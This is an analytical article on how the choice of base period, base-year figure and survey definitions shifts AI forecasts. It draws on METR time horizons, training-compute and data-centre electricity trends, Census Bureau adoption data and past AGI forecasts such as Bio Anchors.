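The confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%. Variances of independent errors add, and 1.14² is about 1.3, so uncertainty in the human times adds roughly 30% to the variance METR reports. The increase is modest because independent errors in different tasks partly cancel.

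Errors that all tasks share do not cancel, which is why ErnestScribbler's systematic error moved horizons by a factor of 2.3. Barry estimated the spread between people's attempts as a standard deviation of 0.78. That corresponds to almost the same factor, 2.2, though both estimates rely on METR's data. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 131 days, the error moves every crossing date by a little over five months.

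The choice of people can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix problems in METR's own code that METR's staff had already fixed. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff, mainly because they did not know the code. A horizon measured against experienced maintainers would be much shorter than METR's, without any change in what AI systems can do.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, but a forecaster should not assume they are as stable with a one-year base period, where Barry's central correction changes the doubling time by 14%.

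#### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler could not test one error that might change the doubling time. If METR's more skilled testers tended to work on the harder tasks, they would have finished them faster than the other testers would have, so the recorded lengths of hard tasks would be too short compared with those of easy tasks. As AI systems progressed from easy tasks to hard ones, their horizons would then appear to grow more slowly than if equally skilled testers had timed every task.

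Suppose the people who attempted eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who attempted eight-minute tasks, with the difference growing steadily in between. METR would measure 5.9 doublings between the two lengths, when a consistent group of people would have produced 6.9. Growth would be 17% faster than measured, and a doubling time of 131 days would become 112. Testing for this requires data on which people attempted which tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that data.

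METR's practice of using only successful attempts could have a similar effect. On many of its longest tasks, fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues expect that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are, and that they may therefore be underestimating the pace of AI progress. They are unsure by how much, because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to AI systems. For example, METR's payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and switch to tasks where they expected to earn more.

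The bias may be in the opposite direction for the shortest tasks in the suite. METR timed its expert employees on tasks of under a minute and outside contractors on longer ones. If contractors would have needed twice as long on the short tasks, and this doubled the measured horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the doubling time since 2019 would lengthen from 196 days to about 218. A trend that starts in 2023 would hardly change.

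The underestimated times for easy problems in SWE-bench Verified show how large an error tied to task length can be. For four of these problems, Kwa and colleagues timed people who did not know the code. Annotators had estimated under 15 minutes for each problem, which Kwa and colleagues converted to 3.9 minutes, but the average measured time was 33 minutes. For two problems that annotators put at one to four hours, the converted estimate of 120 minutes was close to the measured 132.

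Between Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and o1 in December, horizons rose by 2.6 doublings on METR's tasks and 5.9 on SWE-bench Verified. An eightfold error at one end of a scale and almost none at the other could account for much of the gap, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways and six timed problems is a small sample.

### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

Even perfectly accurate human times would not make every doubling of the horizon an equal amount of progress, because difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, a system with ability α completes a task of human length t with probability p, where on average

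log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape, requiring only that longer tasks are not easier on average. In the fuller of their two models, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family tend to be similarly hard.

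To test whether the extra flexibility helped, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the model to four, and predicted the results on the fifth. The flexible models did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance. For six systems in that range, the horizon changed substantially, sometimes to a value outside METR's 95% interval.

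Nguyen and Fithian do not establish why difficulty is nearly flat in this range. One possible reason is that the recorded length of a short task may be a poor measure of how hard the work itself is. In METR's recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

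#### What a flat range does to a base period

A system's 50% horizon is the length at which f equals α/β. If ability rises steadily, the horizon therefore grows at the rate

doublings per year = (yearly rise in α/β) / (slope of f)

The horizon grows faster where the slope in the denominator is smaller. Suppose α/β rises by 2 units a year, and f has a slope of 1 everywhere except between 2 and 30 minutes, where its slope is one quarter. The horizon then doubles every six months outside that range and every six weeks inside it, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

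| Horizon at start of base period | Horizon at end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 8 hours | 4.7 months |
| 2 minutes | 8 hours | 3.8 months |
| 30 minutes | 8 hours | 6.0 months |

Only the base period that starts after the flat range gives the right rate for projecting beyond eight hours. A forecast using the base period that starts at 2 minutes would put month-long tasks almost ten months too early. Starting the base period much earlier reduces the error but does not remove it.

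This problem affects METR's published horizons less than the illustration suggests, because METR fits its curve to a system's results on tasks of every length, which limits the effect of a flat stretch in the middle. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability into minutes, they almost exactly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Their re-estimated horizons differed more from METR's. METR's graph therefore comes close to showing ability on an even scale, even though the minutes on its axis are not always accurate horizons.

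This makes it less likely that the flat range explains why METR's trend is steeper when the fit starts in 2024. The explanation is more likely to hold for a forecaster who uses the re-estimated horizons. That forecaster should either start the base period after the leading systems passed 30 minutes, or fit the trend to ability and then convert it to hours.

Converting ability to hours is harder for thresholds beyond the longest task in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would take about 325 days to grow from 30 hours to 167, or one month of work. If difficulty rose half as fast with task length beyond 30 hours, and ability grew at the same rate, the horizon would reach one month more than five months sooner. If difficulty rose twice as fast, it would reach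 one month almost 11 months later.

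## Base-year figures for computing power, electricity and business use

Some AI forecasts extend trends in data other than test scores, such as the computing power that companies use to train AI systems, the electricity that data centres consume, or the share of businesses that use AI. These quantities have ordinary units, so nobody has to decide how much harder a five-hour task is than a 30-minute one. But someone still has to estimate the base-year figure and decide what it includes, and changing what it includes can move a projection more than an ordinary correction does.

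### Which training runs to count

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI system. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings. The two systems came out about 61 months apart, so these two points alone give a doubling time of about 3.4 months.

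OpenAI first estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.5 months, then corrected this to 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* still quotes the original figure. The correction makes projected growth over five years about 1.4 times as large, but the choice of which systems to include has a much larger effect.

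The largest training runs grew much more slowly after AlphaGo Zero. In the three years after OpenAI published its estimate, the computing power used in the largest known run less than doubled, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time implied growth of about 1,500-fold. From AlexNet to May 2021, the largest run therefore doubled 18 or 19 times in 104 months, or once every 5.4 to 5.7 months. Extending the base period by three and a half years lengthens the doubling time by more than half, without any change to the old figures.

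*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022, based on 123 milestone systems. Sevilla and colleagues chose systems that were important, highly cited or record-setting. OpenAI had instead looked for well-known systems that "used a lot of compute for their time", which favours the largest training runs of each year. If compute grows faster for the largest runs than for the rest, OpenAI's rule will show faster growth.

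Sevilla and colleagues date the last of their three eras from late 2015, when companies began training some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems. A trend line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero starts before that jump and ends after it, so its growth rate includes the jump. Removing a jump of that size leaves between 11.6 and 14.9 doublings in the same 61 months, or one every 4.1 to 5.3 months. Anyone who extends the 3.4-month doubling time is assuming that similar jumps will continue.

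Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, doubling every 5.2 months. The base period starts in 2020, after the jump of late 2015, and the series leaves out game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero because it covers only language models.

| Estimate | Systems | Base period | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
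|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest well-known runs | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 205,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 1,500-fold |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 3,000-fold |

The last two rates are close, but they describe different sets of systems over mostly different years, so neither confirms the other. Both make OpenAI's rate look specific to 2012 to 2017. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that training runs growing at that pace would soon become unaffordable. Forecasts of advanced AI that use compute as an input depend on which of these rates the forecaster picks.

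Epoch AI's rate also includes growth from longer training runs, a source that may soon run out. Since 2020, frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, a limit that frontier runs would reach around 2027. If training time stopped growing and other trends continued, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, doubling every 6.5 months. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster. However, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs already need a rising share of the supply.

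### Data-centre electricity

No meter records the electricity use of all the world's data centres. Researchers usually build the total from the equipment inside them:

energy = hours × overhead × Σ (number of devices × average power per device)

The base-year electricity total is the electricity used by servers, storage and network equipment, multiplied by an overhead factor that accounts for cooling and losses in the power supply. A 10% error in the overhead factor therefore causes a 10% error in the total and in any projection from it.

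A projection P that starts from a base level B and grows at a rate g for T years is B(1 + g)ᵀ. When two projections disagree, logarithms split the gap exactly into a part from the base level and a part from growth:

log(P₁ / P₂) = log(B₁ / B₂) + T × log((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂))

*Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) puts global data center electricity use at 205 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, because more efficient equipment had offset most of the effect of a very large increase in computing. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives about 415 TWh for 2024, after growth of 12% a year over five years. Counting back at that rate gives about 235 TWh in 2019, which fits reasonably well with the 2018 estimate.

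The two sources therefore give roughly the same level for the late 2010s but very different growth rates. Extending the 2010–2018 rate of about 0.7% a year from 205 TWh gives 214 TWh in 2024, about half of the IEA's figure. Growth of 12% a year from the same 205 TWh gives 405 TWh, so a better base-year estimate would not have corrected the slower projection.

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on data centres in the United States estimated that they used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. Both ends of that range start from the 2023 estimate, so they differ only in growth rate, which is about 13% a year for the low end and 27% for the high end. These figures cover only the United States, so they can't be compared directly with the global ones.

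#### A base figure with a wider scope

Some base-year figures appear to disagree because they include different things. An IEA graph from January 2024, described by TechYes, covered both data centres and cryptocurrency mining, but the IEA's newer figures leave mining out. The graph started from roughly 300 TWh in 2019 and reached more than 1,000 TWh in 2026 at the top of the IEA's range, with a central case of just over 800 TWh.

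The newer figures imply about 235 TWh in 2019 and, at the growth rate in the IEA's current outlook, about 555 TWh in 2026. Measured in logarithms, the higher starting figure accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 800 and 555 TWh and about two-fifths of the gap between 1,000 and 555 TWh. Faster growth accounts for the rest. Much of the difference is a change of scope, so someone who compared only the 2026 figures could conclude that the IEA had badly overestimated growth.

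#### The 2026 update

The IEA's latest figures change the recent growth rate much more than the base level. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA reports 17% growth that year. Adding 17% to the 2024 figure of 415 TWh gives about 485 TWh, which matches the 2025 figure in Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, so the IEA appears not to have revised its 2024 figure. The table extends each growth rate to 2030.

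| Starting point | Growth per year | Consumption in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 415 TWh in 2024 | 12% | 819 TWh |
| 485 TWh in 2025 | 12% | 855 TWh |
| 485 TWh in 2025 | 17% | 1,063 TWh |

Updating the base level adds 36 TWh, and replacing five years of growth with the latest year's growth adds another 208 TWh. The IEA itself projects about 950 TWh for 2030, which requires growth of 14.4% a year from 2025.

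Despite the faster growth, the IEA kept its central outlook to 2030 close to the one from 2025, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), because of shortages of equipment such as gas turbines and transformers and delays in connecting to the grid. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA says these bottlenecks make very fast near-term growth less likely, but demand could exceed the outlook after 2030. A trend fitted to past consumption would not account for the bottlenecks or the possibility of higher demand after 2030.

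The wording of such projections can also hide a change of base year. Eco-Business describes data-centre electricity demand as nearly doubling by 2030, whereas an IEA overview describes it as more than doubling. Both give 950 TWh for 2030, which is 1.96 times the 2025 level and 2.29 times the 2024 level. The overview gives data centres' share of world electricity demand in 2025 as 1.5%, the same as the IEA's figure for 2024. With data-centre demand up 17% and total demand up 3%, the share should have risen to about 1.7%, so the 1.5% is probably the 2024 figure mislabelled as 2025.

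### When the Census Bureau changed its question

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks employers every two weeks about business conditions and AI use. From September 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". On November 17, 2025, it began asking whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

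The measured rate of business AI use rose as soon as the survey's wording changed. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, reports 10% for September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% for November under the new. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, averages four surveys at a time to reduce noise and finds a similar rise, from about 10% to about 18%.

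A company that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November without changing how it used AI. Such companies are common in Europe, where surveys record what firms use AI for. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that 35% of AI-using firms in the European Union use it for marketing and sales, and 21% for production. The old American question was also ambiguous. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company might not know whether its work counted as producing goods or services.

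The effect of the new wording differed by industry. Allen found that the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A forecaster who mistook these increases for growth in adoption would conclude that manufacturers had suddenly begun to catch up.

Business adoption of AI did speed up, but before the survey's wording changed in November 2025. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, used only answers to the old question and found that growth in adoption rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg chose that date by searching the data and calls the result exploratory. Goldschlag puts the change in actual use a few months later, at the start of 2025. A break test on the combined series would very probably place the break in November 2025, because the new wording caused a much larger shift than any other in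 the data.

Some published figures seem to combine the two series. Daniel Research Group's *AI Adoption in US Business Is Growing* (2026) forecasts that the share of businesses using AI "to produce goods or services" will rise from 11.2% in 2025 to 18.4% in 2026. The 2026 figure matches the survey's results for use in any business function, so much of this growth probably comes from the new question. The documentation doesn't always prevent this mistake. For example, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) still defines current use as use in producing goods or services when summarizing results under the new wording.

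The opposite mistake is to treat the narrow series as a measure of all AI use. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* argued that adoption had stalled, relying on the old wording, under which firms that used AI accounted for 11% of employment. Under the new wording, the share was 32%.

### A quarter of businesses or four-fifths

By late 2026 the Census figure had reached 25%, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Other American surveys give rates as high as 86%, mostly because they count different things. The figures in the table come from Bonney and colleagues, Allen, the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

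| Survey | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | Firms, each counted once | 18% |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | Firms, weighted by employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employees | 78% |
| Dallas Fed, May 2026 | 313 Texas firms | 67% |
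| US Chamber of Commerce, 2026 | Small businesses | 66% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme | 86% |

Weighting makes a large difference because most firms are very small. Allen notes that firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI far more than small firms do. In the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), the economist John Haltiwanger, who worked on the Census study, says weighting the Census data towards larger firms in AI-intensive industries produces adoption rates of 50% to 70%. Much of the gap between the Census Bureau's figures and those from surveys of business executives therefore comes from who answers and how each answer is weighted.

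The remaining surveys are harder to reconcile. One covers graduates of a training programme for ambitious small businesses, who are unlikely to be typical, and The Tribune notes that the results describe only them. Only about 10% of the businesses in the Census survey's sample responded during the winter of 2025–26. It is still the best source for the share of all American firms, but a forecaster who wants to know how many workers have access to AI should use an employment-weighted series from the start. Taking the base level from one survey and the growth rate from another adds the difference between their definitions to the forecast.

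### Joining two series

Joining two series usually requires an overlap, such as the set of systems that METR measured on both of its task suites. If the old question gives a rate of p and the new one gives q in the same period, multiplying all the old figures by q/p puts them on the new scale. This method assumes that the ratio was the same in earlier years.

That assumption fails for high rates, because multiplying 70% by 1.6 gives 112%. A safer version uses log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which rise in a straight line when adoption follows an S-curve from 0% to 100%. The join then adds a constant to the log-odds of each old figure. If industries respond differently to the new wording, it is better to join each industry's figures separately and then add them up.

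The published Census series with the old wording ends in early October 2025, and the series with the new wording begins six weeks later. Using both wordings for a single two-week cycle would have been enough to compare them, since the survey receives about 20,000 responses per cycle. If the bureau had randomly given half of the respondents each wording, the sampling error in each rate would have been less than about one percentage point.

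Because the old and new questions did not overlap, a forecaster has to estimate what the old one would have shown in November. Extending September's 10% at Poleg's rate of 4.4 percentage points a year gives 10.7%. The new question gave 17.3%, so the change in wording raised the measured rate by a factor of about 1.6. Dividing 17.3% by September's 10% would give 1.73, which wrongly includes two months of real growth in the effect of the new wording.

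The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) allows a partial check because it also asks about 15 separate functions, including the production of goods and the provision of services, and combining those two comes close to the old definition. But this part of the survey covers the past six months, not two weeks, and a list may remind people of uses that a general question does not.

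Applying a ratio from another survey can produce large errors. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Using the European pattern, the St. Louis Fed calculated that the 10% of American firms using AI in production implied 45% using it for any purpose. When the American survey added a question about use for any purpose, the result was 17%. The St. Louis Fed suspects the European survey finds more use because it lists eight specific technologies, while the American survey has a single general question.

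### One projection, with and without the join

In Goldschlag's figures, use under the old wording rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, or by 0.042 a month in log-odds (using natural logarithms). A forecaster who ignores the change of wording and draws a line from 4.6% to November's 17.3% gets 0.067 a month, which is 60% faster.

The join changes the figure for the start of 2024 to about 8% but leaves the growth rate at 0.042, because adding a constant to the old log-odds does not change their slope. Both projections in the table start from 17.3% in November 2025.

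| | May 2026 | November 2026 | Half of businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series run together | 24% | 32% | October 2027 |
| Series joined | 21% | 26% | December 2028 |
| Census result | 19.8% | 25% | – |

The joined projection is about one point too high in both months, while the other is four points too high in May and seven in November. This comparison covers only one year and one series, but the error is in the direction that the change of definition would produce. The dates at which the two projections show half of businesses using AI are 14 months apart.

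A short base period makes the mistake worse because it spreads the same false jump over fewer months. Allen found that the old measure grew by 68%, or 3.9 points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 5.7% at the start of that year. Starting from there and running the old and new figures together without correcting for the jump gives 38% for November 2026, while the joined series gives 27%.

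A full year of data is now available under the new wording, so a forecaster can also avoid joining the old and new series. Over that year, business use grew from 17.3% to 25%, or 0.039 a month in log-odds. At that rate, half of businesses would use AI by about March 2029. Growth was 4.4 percentage points a year before the wording changed and 7.7 points under the new wording. Most of this apparent acceleration comes from the broader question, because dividing 7.7 by 1.6 to convert it to the old scale gives about 4.8 points.

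#### What businesses expect

The survey also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI during the next six months, so their answers give a projection without a fitted trend. Goldschlag found that these answers had tracked later use well under the old wording. In November 2025 the answers implied a rise of about four points, to 21%, which matched the joined projection for May and was slightly above the actual 19.8%.

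Comparing the AI use businesses expected with their later actual use gives a false result when the survey question changed in between. In the autumn of 2025, about 14% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The measured rate was close to 20% by the following spring, which makes businesses look far too cautious, but their expectations were answers to the earlier question, which asked about using AI to produce goods and services. TechInformed, describing Bureau of Economic Analysis research on expected and actual use, notes that the new wording rules out direct comparison.

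In a survey of American businesses, 25% said they use AI and 28.2% said they expect to be using it within six months. The second figure counts every business that expects to be using AI, including most of the 25% that already do, so the expected increase is about three points. In *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис*, the Ukrainian outlet UA.News reports both figures but describes the 28.2% as additional businesses that expect to start using AI, which would put adoption above half by the middle of 2027.

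## Past AI forecasts checked against later data

Most of the error in the survey projection came from one change in wording. Errors in forecasts of advanced AI are harder to diagnose because these forecasts multiply several trends, each with its own base period and starting level. One way to find the cause of an error is to replace one input at a time with its later value and see how far the forecast date moves.

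### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a long report, usually called "biological anchors", on when companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system from five guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. The report then projected the supply:

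effective compute = money spent × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each calculation, so it doubles when better methods reach the same result with half the computation. AGI becomes possible when effective compute reaches the required level, and the report's median date for this was in the early 2050s.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, compares the growth rates in the Bio Anchors report with later estimates from Epoch AI. The 2.8 in the table comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3.

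| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Cotra's forecasts of growth in spending and in calculations per dollar were close, but Cotra did not account for training runs getting longer.

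The efficiency estimate rested mainly on one study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. It had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than they would on building AGI as a whole. This adjustment explains about 30% of the error in algorithmic efficiency, and the study's slower rate explains the rest.

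Nobody has had to revise the six data points. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that efficiency can grow ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. The study therefore measured the wrong quantity for this forecast, and a different start date or cleaner data would not have helped much.

An error in the base level would have mattered much less than the errors in growth rates. With effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, a starting figure ten times too low makes the forecast date for AGI 1.8 years later. If AGI required effective compute 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the 2020 level, roughly the distance Astral Codex Ten describes, constant growth would take 22 years to reach it at Cotra's rates. It would take 13 years with only algorithmic efficiency corrected, and 12 years with everything corrected. Cotra's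 report gave later dates because it weighted several requirements and did not hold growth constant.

#### The model with corrected inputs

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures and got a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes this result to correcting the growth rates.

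The growth rates explain only part of that change. In the interactive version of Davidson's model, they moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also changed the base level, estimating that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks. This put full automation much closer than Davidson had assumed and moved the date to late 2028. The 2030 figure is an average over scenarios in which growth in spending slows by different amounts. The 2.5% is a judgement based on little data, so the corrected model is less well supported than its agreement with current opinion suggests.

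Scott Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that the method was sound but one input was badly wrong. Critics reply that much recent progress came from letting models reason for longer before they answer, which training compute doesn't capture. If so, a forecast based on training compute may arrive at a plausible date partly by luck. Alexander acknowledges that the shift to longer reasoning bent the time-horizon trend in 2024, but thinks it is too small to matter across 12 orders of magnitude.

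Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of any part of the model. Cotra's report still gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, attributed this overconfidence to using single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. With a range of values, the forecast date would have reflected the uncertainty in those inputs.

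### The same model with other people's inputs

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model also compares effective compute with a required amount, but derives that amount from scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's errors fall as training compute grows. The Direct Approach forecasts transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran this model with inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). The ranges in the table are 80% intervals for Epoch AI and 90% intervals for the tournament.

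| | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base spending on the largest training run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

The experts chose the same base spending as Epoch AI, so the 16-year gap between the experts' dates and Epoch AI's comes from growth rates. The superforecasters chose a lower base, but at the middle of their growth ranges, effective compute would make up the difference in 16 months at most, and sooner if chips also got cheaper. Hadshar found that growth in spending affected the model's dates most, closely followed by algorithmic efficiency.

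The tournament forecasters expected slow growth because they gave a short, recent base period, which happened to be flat, more weight than the long trend. Some noted that the cost of the largest training run had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others pointed out that an earlier trend implied a run costing at least $200 million by 2021, while GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million.

The tournament's question on algorithmic efficiency used the same AlexNet measure that Cotra had used. Both groups' forecast ranges lie almost entirely below the measure's past growth of 1.7-fold a year. One team argued that such rapid gains usually revert to the mean.

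The later estimate of 3.0-fold a year is within Epoch AI's range and far above the other two. Epoch AI also produced that estimate, so this is not an independent test. The spending forecasts were also too low. If spending had grown 20% a year, the top of the experts' range, cheaper chips and longer runs would have had to triple the available computation every year to produce 3.6-fold growth, and chips have never improved at anything like that rate.

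The inputs explain only some of the disagreement. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the two figures are 65% and 16%. Most forecasters evidently did not believe that enough computation would by itself lead to transformative AI.

Epoch AI has since changed its inputs more than once. In July 2023 it replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with an estimate based on image-recognition data, which lowered the rate. In October it raised the rate and began fitting the trend in spending to all significant training runs instead of only the largest. Its text now gives spending growth of 146% to 246% a year, but the simulation in its appendix still matches the old range. The model's median is now 2029, seven years earlier than in Hadshar's comparison. Other changes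 to the code make it impossible to say how much of the shift came from the choice of training runs.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

A January 2026 post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon by December, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The forecast covers less than a year, so later data can test it directly.

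In March, Cotra calculated what three base periods would have implied, starting from a horizon of five hours on January 1. That starting date was wrong, because the five-hour estimate was for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on November 24. The last column uses the corrected date.

| Base period | Doubling time | End of 2026, from January 1 | End of 2026, from November 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
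| 2024–2025 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

The wrong date lowered the projection on the long trend by about 12%. METR's upward revision of Opus 4.5's time horizon that month would have added 11%. Starting the base period in 2024 instead of 2019 multiplies the projection by 2.6, so the base period mattered far more than the starting level or the revision. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, and concluded that using only the previous year's data would probably have worked better.

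#### What a 12-hour measurement could show

After METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess for December to over 100 hours. But a new projection depends heavily on its starting point within the estimate's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The next table extends the long and short trends from the model's release on February 5 to the end of the year.

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
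|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 16 hours | 35 hours | 194 hours |
| 118 days | 37 hours | 83 hours | 456 hours |

Changing the base period multiplies the result by 2.4, while the top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom. If the true horizon was near the bottom of the interval, the new model was no further ahead than the long trend had implied. One measurement this imprecise could not show whether the long or the short base period was better.

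Cotra also had evidence that did not depend on the fitted curve. The suite contained 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in about six attempts, and four every time. This makes a horizon near five hours less plausible, although most of the task lengths were estimates.

Later results favour the shorter base periods. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information on the November update from Kinniment and colleagues. According to that report, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates GPT-6 Astra to September. For the middle of that month, the three trends starting from Opus 4.5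 projected horizons of about 13, 28 and 34 hours. A 40-hour work week is longer than all three, and about three times the 13 hours projected from the long base period.

"About a work week" is a rough figure, and METR had changed its tasks since January, but rounding is unlikely to explain a threefold gap. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from September, they would reach almost 80 hours by the end of December. That is well above Cotra's January median and somewhat below the revised guess.

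#### A revenue forecast with the wrong baseline

An earlier forecast by Cotra shows how an error in the base level can affect a forecast. In December 2024, Cotra predicted that the annualized revenue of leading AI companies would grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion in a year. Revenue reached $30.5 billion. The survey organizers had supplied the $4.5 billion figure, and Planned Obsolescence mentions a friend's estimate that the true figure was about $6.4 billion.

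Cotra had multiplied the baseline by 3.8. Applying the same multiple to the corrected baseline of $6.4 billion gives $24 billion, which removes about 60% of the forecast's error, measured in logarithms. The correction also lowers the estimate of actual growth from 6.8-fold to 4.8-fold. The low baseline made the forecast too low and actual growth look too high, so a forecaster who adjusted for the miss without checking the baseline would project too much growth next time.

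Some series are much less sensitive to these choices. Cotra forecast a top ECI score of 169 at the end of 2026, based on a record of 154 and growth of 15.5 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives more recent rates of 14 points a year since late 2024, in Epoch AI's estimate, and 16.4 since August 2025, in a version of the index that OpenAI runs internally. After one year, projections from these two rates differ by only 2.4 points, or about half a doubling of the time horizon.

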